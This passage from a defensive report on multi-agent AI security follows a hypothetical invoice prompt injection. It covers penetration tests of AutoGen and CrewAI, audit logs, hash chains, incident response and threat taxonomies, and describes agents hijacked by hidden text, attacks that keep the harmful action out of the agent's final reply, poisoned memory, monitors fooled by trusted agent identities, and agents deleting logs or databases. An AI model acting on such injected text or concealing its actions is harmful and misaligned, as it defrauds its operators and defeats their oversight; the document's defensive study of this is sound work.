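*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025) compared AutoGen and CrewAI more directly. Nguyen and Husain built the same imitation university system in both, with specialised agents for areas such as finance and registration, and tried 13 attacks with five models. AutoGen's agents rejected 52.3% of the attacks and CrewAI's rejected 30.8%. Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen did better because it passes the whole conversation to the next agent, which can then detect something suspicious. CrewAI's orchestrator often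 rewrites the task and may remove the warning signs.

That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately from the other differences between the frameworks. They also ran each of the 130 combinations only once. Seven of the 13 attacks only tried to extract details such as the agents' names, instructions and tools, and one was a request for legitimate student data, so refusing it doesn't really count as a security success. An attempt counted as successful even if a safeguard outside the model blocked it, whereas Lazer and colleagues required a real effect.

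The studies differ on which framework is safer. With GPT-4o-mini, Triedman and colleagues' web attack succeeded in 43% of runs on CrewAI and in 88% to 100% on AutoGen, whereas Nguyen and Husain ranked AutoGen as the safer of the two. In the twelve experiments, AutoGen was the only framework to resist every injected wording, but it also had the highest rate of session poisoning. A company therefore has little reason to expect its choice of framework to keep it safe.

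In all three studies, agents often acted on text from other agents without establishing who had the right to ask, and one agent's caution or lack of permissions didn't reliably protect the rest. The studies used models from 2024 or 2025, so their attack success rates probably overstate the danger with the best current models. The protection in the eleventh experiment depends less on the model, because the software withheld the tool from the agent that received the order. Dana's company could do the same by giving the finance agent its tool for changing bank accounts only when the request comes from Dana.

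## What can an audit log establish about an agent's actions?

Suppose the hidden text in Dana's invoice worked and nobody noticed. Three weeks later, the supplier calls to ask why the company hasn't paid. The payment service's log contains this entry:

```
2026-10-05 10:12:41  create-payment  ALLOWED
user=dana  actor=finance-agent  scope=create-payments
supplier=311  invoice=2217  amount=1840.00  account=on-file
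```

Every field in the payment's log entry is accurate. Dana asked for the payment, the finance agent was allowed to make it, the company owed the money, and it went to the account on file. But the finance agent had put a stranger's account number on file a minute earlier, and the supplier database logged that edit as allowed too. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the logs also "appear legitimate" because the attacker acts through a trusted agent, which delays detection.

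Companies keep audit logs for four purposes, and this entry serves none of them well:

| Purpose | Question about the payment | What the entry provides |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Who is responsible? | Dana and the finance agent, but not the author of the hidden text |
| Reconstruction | How did it happen? | The time and amount, but nothing about the invoice's text or the edit |
| Detection | Is anything wrong? | No sign of it, because legitimate payments look the same |
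| Deterrence | Does the log discourage fraud? | It may discourage Dana's colleagues, but not a model or an outsider whose name never appears |

### What Dana can and cannot deny

Attribution is strongest when the log supports non-repudiation, meaning a party can't credibly deny an action later. The usual tool is a digital signature, which would tie each order to the finance agent's key. If Dana signs her request, she can't deny asking the orchestrator to settle the invoices.

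She can still truthfully deny asking for a new bank account. To tie her to that edit, the company would need her signature on an approval that lists the supplier and the new account number. Even then, the signature would prove only that she approved the edit, perhaps as one of sixty requests that morning. Booth and colleagues treated this problem as unsolved in February 2026, when they asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner".

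Logs can also leave the limits of a delegation unclear. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent platforms, cites research showing that different delegations can produce identical logs. The orchestrator might have told the finance agent to pay the invoices, or to pay them and update supplier details where necessary. The payment entry would be the same in both cases, but editing supplier details would exceed only the first instruction.

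### A fuller record

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, includes a sample log entry that links a tool call to its session, user, model, agent version, plan and policy decision. A similar record of Dana's payment, with a source for each argument, might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:12:41Z",
  "session": "4410",
  "user": "dana",
  "delegated_by": "orchestrator",
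  "agent_instance": "finance-agent-7",
  "model_version": "2026-09",
  "prompt_version": "12",
  "tool": "create-payment",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": {"value": "311", "source": "supplier database"},
    "amount": {"value": "1840.00", "source": "email 5093, attachment"},
    "account": {"value": "ending 6172", "source": "edit 8841"}
  },
  "policy_decision": {"result": "allowed", "policy_version": "14"},
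  "approval": "none required"
}
```

An investigator would look up edit 8841 and find that the account number came from the reader agent's summary. The record of that summary would point to the attachment in email 5093. The model and prompt versions would show whether this was still the agent the company approved in March.

The source fields are the hardest to fill in when a value has passed through a language model. An account number is easier to trace than most values. If its digits appear in the attachment and nowhere else in the agents' context, they almost certainly came from the attachment. This method doesn't work for the decision to edit the record, which has no digits to search for.

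*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that leaving a single field out of a record can make a whole class of questions unanswerable. Suppose the company requires approval for every change of bank account. If its records have no approval field, an auditor can't determine whether the finance agent complied, however many events the platform logs. The paper therefore allows three verdicts: the agent complied with the policy, the agent violated it, or the record is insufficient to tell.

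An audit log should also record failed attempts. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, the auditor can't tell whether the agent was working around the policy. Keeping such records need not slow the agent much. In their tests, checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

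### What a hash chain proves

A log is weak evidence if someone could have changed it after the fraud. The common protection is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function H turns any text into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same value. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i and h(i) is its hash. Suppose entry 2 records the edit to the supplier's account and entry 3 records the payment. If someone later alters the account number in entry 2, the entry no longer matches h(2). If they recompute h(2), h(3) no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

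An intruder who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every hash from that point on, or cut off the last entries. The company therefore has to keep a recent hash somewhere he can't reach, or sign it with a key he doesn't have. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) extends a design that periodically writes the latest hash to a blockchain. For one company, a separate server with its own administrators would probably be enough.

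The technique predates language-model agents, and *AUDITA* (2026) traces it to earlier work on tamper-evident logs in distributed systems. Standards are at an early stage. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force defines hash-chained audit records for agents, with optional signatures. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems but doesn't require cryptographic protection of the logs.

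A valid chain, checked against a hash stored elsewhere, proves that the entries up to that hash are exactly what the software wrote, in the original order. It doesn't prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them or that the instruction behind a payment was genuine, so the log of Dana's fraudulent payment could have a valid chain.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these limits. They added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and modified its surrounding code to write a false log. In 14 runs the code left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

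Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with the software. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap occurred in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Careful readers don't reliably notice such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a human panel detected 37% of the altered copies. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals.

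A second log, written by different software, was far more useful. Dai and colleagues' test environment recorded what passed between the agent's code, the model and the outside world. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, although they relied on language models to read the source code.

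Dana's company can already check some of the orchestrator's log against the logs kept by the mail server, supplier database and payment service. If the orchestrator's log omits a payment, the payment service's log will show it. But comparing the two wouldn't expose the fraud, because both would accurately record the same authorized payment.

Entries can also disappear when several agents write to one log at the same time, and the chain would still verify if the lost entries never entered it. Jing measured losses of 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A lock that let only one program write at a time eliminated the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

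### The agent's own explanation

The company could ask the finance agent why it changed the account, but the answer may not describe what caused the change, because a model produces such an answer the way it produces any other text. The agent might answer that the supplier had sent new bank details, which sounds reasonable and would match the reader agent's summary.

The reasoning that some models write out before they act is better evidence because it dates from the time of the action, but it is often incomplete. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. A model might need it for a hard calculation, but probably not for copying an account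 number into a form.

An attacker can also try to control the agent's explanation of its actions. Most scenarios in the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* required the attacker to keep the harmful action out of the agent's final reply. In one example, an agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, then gives the user an ordinary summary that omits it. Seven scenarios required only the harmful action, so not every successful attack involved concealment. The attackers also knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would.

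An investigator can still use an agent's explanation as a lead. If the finance agent's reasoning mentions an attachment, the investigator should open it. But developers of the leading models typically don't show customers the full reasoning, so the company may have only the final reply.

### Running the agent again

Investigators of ordinary software often reproduce a failure by running the program again with the same input, but an agent may act differently the second time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output of hosted models varies even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choice. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of the arithmetic affects the answer, and that order can depend on how many other customers' requests the provider is processing at the same time.

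*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the variation in 60,000 agent runs. One model's score on the same tasks ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% over ten repetitions. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation between repetitions and sometimes increased it.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives more encouraging results. It cites a study in which more than 98% of tokens were identical when researchers regenerated a model's output with fixed settings, and another that achieved exact repetition on fixed hardware. In its own tests, agents that write code repeated their output perfectly, but agents that write prose did not. These findings are compatible with the variation in agent runs, because one different token can change a tool call and everything that follows. Dana's company also can't keep the hardware fixed if it rents the model from a provider.

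It can avoid part of the problem by recording every reply from the model. Investigators can rerun the ordinary code with the recorded replies and reconstruct the agent's state just before the edit. To test whether the white sentence caused the edit, they could run the agent from that state many times, with and without the sentence, using simulated tools that move no money. If the agent changed the account in 60 of 100 runs with the sentence and in none without it, the sentence was very probably the cause. This test requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

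Automatic analysis of existing logs is a weak way to find the step responsible for a failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test on failures of multi-agent systems in which the best of three early methods found that step in 14.2% of cases.

### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

Many companies use software that learns an account's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when that behaviour changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in their 2026 guidance that such tools can miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity until a confirmed anomaly appears. The warning is based on the agencies' expert judgement rather than a measured detection rate, but Dana's case shows why it is plausible.

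If one supplier a month changes banks, six months of monitoring the finance agent will have recorded about six such edits, each followed by a payment. The fraudulent edit, the seventh, fits the same pattern. Monitoring would work better against an attacker who changed forty accounts in an hour. The agencies also point out that agents behave differently even when they receive identical prompts. A monitor that allows for this variation has to accept a wider range of actions as normal, so an attacker can do more without being detected.

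A fixed rule is more useful here. If every change of bank account raised an alarm, nearly all the alarms would be false, but there would be few enough for someone to check each one. The agencies also recommend using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system logs, and automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Those measures would catch an agent that misreports its payments, but in Dana's case the reports and the logs agree.

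### Tracing standards and the privacy of prompts

A company that uses several frameworks needs them to write compatible records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats for this. A trace follows one request through several programs, and each operation along the way is a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for the details of an agent's work. They cover only part of the fuller record:

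| Detail of Dana's payment | Field for an agent's run |
|---|---|
| Agent and its version | Yes, when available |
| Model | Yes, when available |
| Session | Conversation ID, when available |
| Developer's instructions | Optional, off by default |
| Tool arguments | Optional, within the stored messages |
| Source of each argument | None |
| Policy decision and approval | None |

A company can add its own fields for the missing details, but other companies' tools may not be able to interpret them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods, calls for a shared way to record what influenced a tool's arguments and which memories are no longer valid.

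The conventions may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release.

Prompts and outputs aren't logged by default because, as OpenTelemetry warns, they are likely to contain personal data. In Dana's case, they would include suppliers' bank details, employees' names and any unrelated emails that the reader agent opened. Anyone who broke into the log could read all of it in one place. But if the company doesn't store the text, its log won't contain the white sentence or the summary that repeated it.

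As a compromise, the company can store the text separately, with stricter access and a deletion date, and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain. It should add a secret random value to the text before computing each hash, because otherwise someone could find an account number by hashing every possible one. But if the company keeps prompts for only two weeks, the reader agent's summary will be gone a week before the supplier calls.

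### Responding to the fraud

To respond, the company first needs a list of every token from that session, because cancelling Dana's own token may leave the others valid. Meanwhile, it can block the finance agent's identity at the payment service and the supplier database. This also stops legitimate payments, so someone has to be ready to make the urgent ones by hand.

Next, the company has to stop any sub-agents. The agencies warn that operators can't always see which sub-agents an agent has started. The platform should therefore record each sub-agent's parent, so that a single command can stop the whole group and delete its waiting tasks. It must also prevent stopped agents from resuming from a saved checkpoint, because the checkpoint may contain the poisoned summary.

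The company should copy the logs, the memory and the invoice before anyone cleans up. The agencies recommend requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs, and denying agents write access to logs. In another of their scenarios, a user asks an update agent to tidy up while it installs a patch, so the agent deletes the firewall logs.

If the company uses a language model to investigate, that model will read the attacker's text in the logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that when agents run IT systems, attackers can steer them by manipulating the monitoring data the agents read. The investigating agent should therefore have no tools that change anything.

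The poisoned memory is harder to find than the false account number. A search for the digits finds every copy of the number, but not a planted instruction to skip a safeguard. If the memory has provenance, the company can work forward from the invoice:

1. Mark every memory entry that an agent wrote after the invoice entered its context.
2. Find every later session that retrieved a marked entry, and mark what those sessions wrote afterwards.
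3. Repeat until no new entries turn up.
4. Block the marked entries, then restore those that a person has checked against an independent source.

This marks many harmless entries, since most of what an agent writes after reading an invoice is unrelated to the attack. Without provenance, the company would have to restore a copy of the memory from before the invoice arrived and lose three weeks of genuine updates.

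The company can restore the supplier's old account number in seconds, and a search for other payments to the false account will show whether more money is missing. It can ask the bank to recall the transfer, but the attacker has probably emptied the account by now. The company also has to remove the invoice from the mailbox before the agents start work again.

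## Which threat taxonomies are in use, and what do they cover?

Dana's company has to choose a category when it writes up the fraud. Security teams use categories to plan tests, count incidents and decide who should fix what. The company could call the poisoned invoice an injection, a payment fraud or a case of excessive permissions, and each label suggests a different fix.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, divides threat modelling into four steps. A team describes its system, looks for what can go wrong, plans defences and then judges whether they are sufficient. A threat taxonomy is a checklist for the second step.

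### STRIDE

The best-known checklist for ordinary software is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six categories of threat, each of which violates a property that secure software should have.

| Category | Property that fails | Does the poisoned invoice fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Barely. The text poses as a supplier's notice, but the attacker never logs in as anyone |
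| Tampering | Integrity | Partly. The supplier's record ends up false, but an agent with permission to edit it made the change |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | As a consequence. The log links the edit to Dana, who can truthfully deny asking for it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | No. Nothing secret leaves the company |
| Denial of service | Availability | No. Every system keeps running |
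| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Partly. A stranger with no permissions gets an account number changed, but nobody's permissions grew |

An analyst usually applies STRIDE to a diagram of the system, considering the six categories for each component and connection. For the connection between the mailbox and the reader agent, she would ask whether someone could tamper with an invoice in transit, and encryption would be a good defense. But the attacker wrote the invoice, and it arrived unaltered. STRIDE has no category that would lead her to ask whether the reader agent will treat the invoice's text as an instruction, because it dates from a time when engineers assumed that data and instructions were separate.

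STRIDE wouldn't lead an analyst to discover prompt injection, though an analyst who already knows about it can file it under tampering or elevation of privilege. STRIDE works much better for a stolen key, which is plainly spoofing, and that category points to the right remedy, stronger proof of identity. OWASP similarly considers STRIDE rooted in traditional vulnerabilities and in need of expansion for AI.

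### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the list that introduced least agency, sorts risks by what goes wrong with an agent. The descriptions in this table follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the incidents come from Sotiropoulos and colleagues' announcement of the list. ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

| Code | Risk | What happens | Incident |
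|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions or content redirect an agent's goals or plans | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses legitimate tools in unsafe ways or combinations | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles | None named |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside agents, tools, registries or updates are malicious or altered | GitHub's MCP server |
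| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code that an agent writes or runs gives an attacker control | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False stored content influences later reasoning and actions | Gemini's long-term memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, intercepts or changes messages between agents | None named |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows | None named |
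| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts an agent too much and approves something harmful | None named |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent drifts or is compromised, and acts beyond its intended scope | Replit's database deletion |

According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed to the list. It therefore reflects informed opinion and public incidents, and its numbering is not a measured order of frequency.

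The ten entries describe different parts of an attack. Goal hijack is a cause, memory poisoning names the component affected, and cascading failure is an outcome. Dana's invoice is a goal hijack when the model accepts the hidden text and tool misuse when the finance agent edits the supplier's record. Whether the reader agent's summary also counts as insecure communication depends on the definition. Microsoft's definition requires weak authentication or integrity checks, and the summary would pass both. Sotiropoulos also includes a lack of "semantic validation", meaning that nobody checked what the message meant, which describes the summary well.

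The GitHub incident is also hard to classify. OWASP classifies it as a supply-chain risk, but in the attack Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta, nobody had tampered with GitHub's server. The attacker's text came from a public issue, much as it came from an invoice in Dana's case, so goal hijack would fit at least as well. A company that relied on the supply-chain label would verify the server's origin and find nothing wrong.

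OWASP puts its own version of the poisoned invoice in yet another category, human-agent trust exploitation. In the scenario, which Auth0's *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them* recounts, an assistant reads a poisoned supplier invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. A finance manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment without checking. OWASP chooses this category because the manager performs the final, audited action and the agent's influence leaves no trace. The category for the same document therefore depends on whether a person approved the payment.

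### OWASP's longer list

For detailed threat modelling, OWASP also maintains a list of seventeen threats, numbered T1 to T17, in version 1.1 of its guide. OWASP derives them from a reference diagram of an agent's parts. Analysts find the relevant threats by answering questions such as whether the agent plans its own steps or relies on stored memory.

The detail is useful because it separates attacks that need different defences. One worked example concerns an agent that processes employees' expense claims. A fraudster could attack it in several ways:

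- He submits slightly altered false claims until the agent, which learns from experience, accepts the pattern as normal (T1, memory poisoning).
- He hides text in a receipt that leads the agent to value speed over verification (T6, intent breaking and goal manipulation).
- He triggers thousands of trivial approval requests, so that tired reviewers approve his large claim along with the rest (T10, overwhelming the human in the loop).

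A filter on incoming documents might catch the hidden text, but it wouldn't stop the false claims, which contain no instructions. The flood of approval requests requires a limit on how many the agent can make.

OWASP's worked example of an office assistant shows how much the threats overlap. It applies eleven of the seventeen threats to the assistant, and the examples for eight of them begin with an indirect prompt injection. The label depends on what the injected text leads the assistant to do next, such as writing to memory, running code or updating customer records. In the example for T15, human manipulation, the assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user transfers money to the attacker.

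An accident without an attacker belongs under T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviours. OWASP's summary table defines this threat as harm that arises "without direct malicious input", but elsewhere in the same guide the description of T7 includes attackers who exploit prompt injection, and the office assistant example is an injection attack. A company that counts its T7 incidents could therefore be combining two different problems. Injection attacks call for keeping hostile text away from the agent, which would not prevent accidents that occur even when every document is genuine.

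The guide is still changing. According to its text, supply chains need no separate entry because OWASP's list for language-model applications already covers them, but the current table includes supply chain compromise as T17.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sorts by what an attacker does. Its ATT&CK catalogue lists techniques that attackers use against ordinary networks, and ATLAS applies the same format to AI systems. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting in or staying in, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An investigator could describe the fraud against Dana's company as a series of techniques:

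1. The attacker puts hidden text in an invoice that the agents will read (indirect prompt injection).
2. The text causes the finance agent to use its tool for editing supplier records (AI agent tool invocation).
3. If the reader agent also saves the false account number, it can influence later payment runs (AI agent context poisoning).

This format suits people who plan simulated attacks or write detection rules, because they can look for a way to interrupt each step. It also handles the overlap between categories in OWASP's lists, because an incident that involves three techniques gets three labels in order instead of having to fit under one.

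ATLAS first covered AI systems in general. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents, including context poisoning, which means manipulating what an agent's model reads to influence its answers or actions. In May, MITRE (2026) described a further expansion for agents and language models, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than ten mitigations. One mitigation, such as removing a tool, can defeat several techniques, so the smaller number of mitigations isn't alarming in itself.

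Every ATLAS technique describes something an adversary does, so the catalogue has no natural place for an agent's own mistakes, such as a finance agent paying the wrong company. A team that builds all its tests from ATLAS could fail to test for them.

### Sorting by layer and by time

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group, published MAESTRO in 2025. It covers threats within and between seven layers of an agent system: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and recommends that practitioners consider it. OWASP didn't use it for its own guide, partly because a formal method can deter newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers threats to traditional software and machine learning.

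Chu gives the best argument for classifying threats by layer. Categories based on the type of attack can group problems that need different repairs, so a designer who knows only the type of attack can't tell where to put the control. "Adversarial input", for example, covers both numerical changes to a model's input and a document that plants false memories. Developers can reduce the first by changing the model and the second by changing how the agent stores information.

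Chu's own scheme also has seven layers: foundation (the model), cognitive (planning and reasoning), memory, tool execution, multi-agent coordination, ecosystem and governance. It adds four classes of time, which none of the other schemes uses as a way of sorting:

- T1: the attack happens within a single call to the model.
- T2: it lasts for one session.
- T3: it builds up across sessions, by way of stored memory.
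- T4: the harmful content is in the model's weights or training data, or there is no separate piece of harmful content at all.

An attack's duration determines how long a company must keep its records. A short retention period may be enough to investigate a T1 attack but not a T3 attack that takes a month.

Chu placed 116 papers in the resulting grid of 28 cells, with some papers in more than one cell. The six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest classes make up about a fifth of the grid but held only nine of the 144 placements (6.3%). Seven cells contained no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks.

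One person assigned all the papers to cells, and one of the rules may have exaggerated this gap. When a paper's place was unclear, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster class, which moved papers away from the cells that turned out to be nearly empty. Another rule had the opposite effect, because it admitted recent preprints with few citations if they covered a neglected area. The share stayed below 9% when Chu varied the coding, so the gap is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. The search also excluded conference talks, vendors' advisories and red-team reports. An empty cell therefore means that academic papers offer no defence, but companies may have one that they haven't published.

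Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. A virus scanner, for example, shouldn't be expected to detect a false memory. But few business frauds stay in one layer. The false account number is stored in memory and does harm only when the finance agent orders a payment, which happens at the tool execution layer. A delay between an edit to the account number and a payment could therefore stop the fraud without detecting anything in memory.

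### Microsoft's new and existing failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in 2025. It separates failures that are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from those that already occur in other AI systems, such as memory poisoning and prompt injection through outside content. It also separates security failures from safety failures, which can harm people without any attack.

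Microsoft's taxonomy lists prompt injection as an existing failure because it affected chatbots before companies gave them payment tools, but firewalls and parameterised queries don't solve it. A manager who sees Dana's invoice under "existing" might wrongly conclude that the company's current controls cover it. The division is more useful to a team that already tests chatbots, because it shows which tests the team can adapt for agents and which it has to create.

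### The agencies' five categories

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort risks by what an organisation has to manage. Dana's company could have a problem in each of their five categories:

- Privilege: the finance agent can edit all 400 supplier records, so one successful attack can do a lot of damage.
- Design and configuration: someone gave both agents the same service account before the system went live.
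- Behaviour: an agent meets its goal in a way that nobody intended, as with the agent that disables security updates to keep a server running.
- Structure: a false entry spreads from the reader agent to the finance agent through the shared memory.
- Accountability: the log shows who held the permissions but not whose text caused the payment.

These categories are too broad for designing tests, but a company can assign each one to a team, such as privilege to the identity team and accountability to the audit team. The categories are also useful to executives who won't read a list of attack techniques.

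### The same four events under each scheme

Four events in Dana's company illustrate the differences. In the first, the poisoned invoice leads the finance agent to change an account. In the second, a thief steals the finance agent's key and uses it to make payments himself. In the third, the reader agent saves a false account number to the shared memory, and the finance agent uses it weeks later. In the fourth, with no attacker involved, the finance agent takes an account number from an old email and pays the wrong company.

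| Scheme | Poisoned invoice | Stolen key | False memory | Overstep without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Spoofing | Tampering | No clear place |
| OWASP Top 10 | ASI01, ASI02 | ASI03 | ASI06 | ASI10, loosely |
| OWASP's seventeen threats | T6, T2 | T9, identity spoofing | T1 | T7 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection | Valid accounts | AI agent context poisoning | None |
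| MAESTRO | Agent frameworks | Deployment and infrastructure | Data operations | Foundation models |
| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection (existing) | Agent impersonation (new), loosely | Memory poisoning (existing) | Misinterpretation of instructions (existing) |
| The agencies | Privilege | Privilege | Structure | Behaviour |
| Chu | Tool execution, T2 | Tool execution, if at all | Memory, T3 | Governance, T4 |

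Careful analysts could disagree about several of these placements. The placements in MAESTRO are especially uncertain because the invoice passes through several layers before it does any harm.

The stolen key is the easiest case to classify under the schemes with classical roots. In ATLAS it falls under "valid accounts", a technique also found in ATT&CK, because stolen credentials work the same way whether or not the account belongs to an agent. It fits Chu's scheme least well, because that scheme covers only threats that arise from the design of agents. A company that relied only on an agent-specific list might therefore neglect the kind of attack that Salesloft Drift's customers suffered.

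Most of the schemes label the false memory well. STRIDE's "tampering" is the weakest label because it suggests that someone altered a stored record and that checksums would therefore help, which they don't here.

The overstep fits worst, because STRIDE and ATLAS describe the actions of adversaries and have no real place for it. The "Rogue agents" category in OWASP's Top 10 is a poor description of an agent that guessed wrong while trying to pay a bill. Sotiropoulos attributes rogue behaviour to repeated injections, drift or compromised components, none of which need be present here. The label might also lead the company to replace the agent, when a rule against taking account numbers from old emails would be enough.

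The overlaps make incident statistics hard to compare. If one company counts Dana's invoice as goal hijack, another as tool misuse and a third as both, their totals will differ even though all three had the same incident. Shifat and colleagues had the same problem when they sorted advisories by OWASP's earlier list. A company can partly avoid this problem by recording how the attacker got in, which component accepted the content and what changed before adding category codes.

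Agreement between the schemes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people worked on several of them and could have overlooked the same threats. Ken Huang of the CSA, who created MAESTRO, contributed to OWASP's guide. Zenity's technology chief sat on the review board for OWASP's Top 10, and Zenity helped MITRE write its agent techniques. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team reviewed the Top 10, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's list of threats.

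None of the schemes measures how likely an event is at Dana's company or how much it would cost. Both depend on what the company's agents can read and do, which deployment taxonomies cover.

### A comparison of sixteen frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a March 2026 response to a NIST request for information, compares the coverage of 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS and OWASP's agentic work. The researchers compiled 193 threats in nine categories and scored each framework against every threat on a three-point scale. OWASP had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Non-determinism, meaning that an agent may act differently each time, had the lowest average score across all the frameworks (1.231), followed by data leakage (1.340). Five threats received no coverage from any framework.

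The abstract also claims that no framework covers the majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's 65.3%. If that figure means that OWASP's work covers 126 of the 193 threats, then it is a weighted average of OWASP's shares of the nine categories, because each threat belongs to one category. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so OWASP would have to cover at least 65.3% of some category.

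Another interpretation removes the contradiction. The researchers expected a framework to average at least 2, so the scale presumably runs from 1 for no coverage to 3 for full coverage. If they divided OWASP's average score by the maximum, then:

average score = 0.653 × 3 ≈ 1.96

This is just below the expected 2. But dividing by 3 inflates the percentages, because a framework that covers nothing still scores 1 on every threat and gets 33.3%. A fairer measure would start at zero:

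coverage = (average score − 1) / (3 − 1)

| | Average score | Divided by 3 | Measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic work | 1.96 | 65.3% | 48% |
| Data leakage, all frameworks | 1.340 | 44.7% | 17% |
| Non-determinism, all frameworks | 1.231 | 41.0% | 12% |
| A framework that covers nothing | 1.000 | 33.3% | 0% |

At 48%, OWASP's work would fall just short of a majority, in line with the claim. But if the nine categories carried equal weight, OWASP could score below 2 in all of them only if it scored at least about 1.63 in each. Its coverage would have to be very even, including on non-determinism, where the average framework scores far lower. Either way, the 65.3% does not show that OWASP covers two thirds of the threats to agents.

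The low scores for non-determinism are more believable, since most security tests assume that a system that passes today will behave the same way tomorrow. If the finance agent refuses a poisoned invoice in ten tests, it may still accept it the eleventh time. The schemes in the earlier table hardly address non-determinism because they list things that can happen, while non-determinism is a reason to doubt the tests for all of them.

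The study's list of threats also has weaknesses. A language model generated about 1,700 candidates from a long technical description of agent systems. The abstract describes expert validation, but the method description mentions only a first review by one professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI. The researchers scored the frameworks themselves, and others might have scored them differently.

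The choice of threats also affects the ranking. The researchers instructed the model to explain why each threat differed from those facing a single AI system, so frameworks that mainly cover ordinary risks were bound to do badly, even if those risks cause most of the losses. Some of the supposedly distinct threats are familiar. In one, twenty agents share a database password, so nobody can tell from the log which of them read the salary table. Shared service accounts have long caused the same problem. The catalogue also describes, in two separate places, tools that run unseen behind inline suggestions, so at least some of its entries overlap.

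Other entries are specific enough to be useful. In one, an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday, knowing the system will carry it out if nobody answers within two hours. A broad category such as human-agent trust exploitation might not prompt Dana's company to check what its approval system does over a weekend.

OWASP ranks first overall and for the design phase, but the highest scores for development and operation went to a toolkit for responsible use of generative AI from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The ranking predates the agencies' guidance and MITRE's announcement, both from May 2026, so it is weak evidence of how ATLAS would score now.

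## How can two agent deployments be compared?

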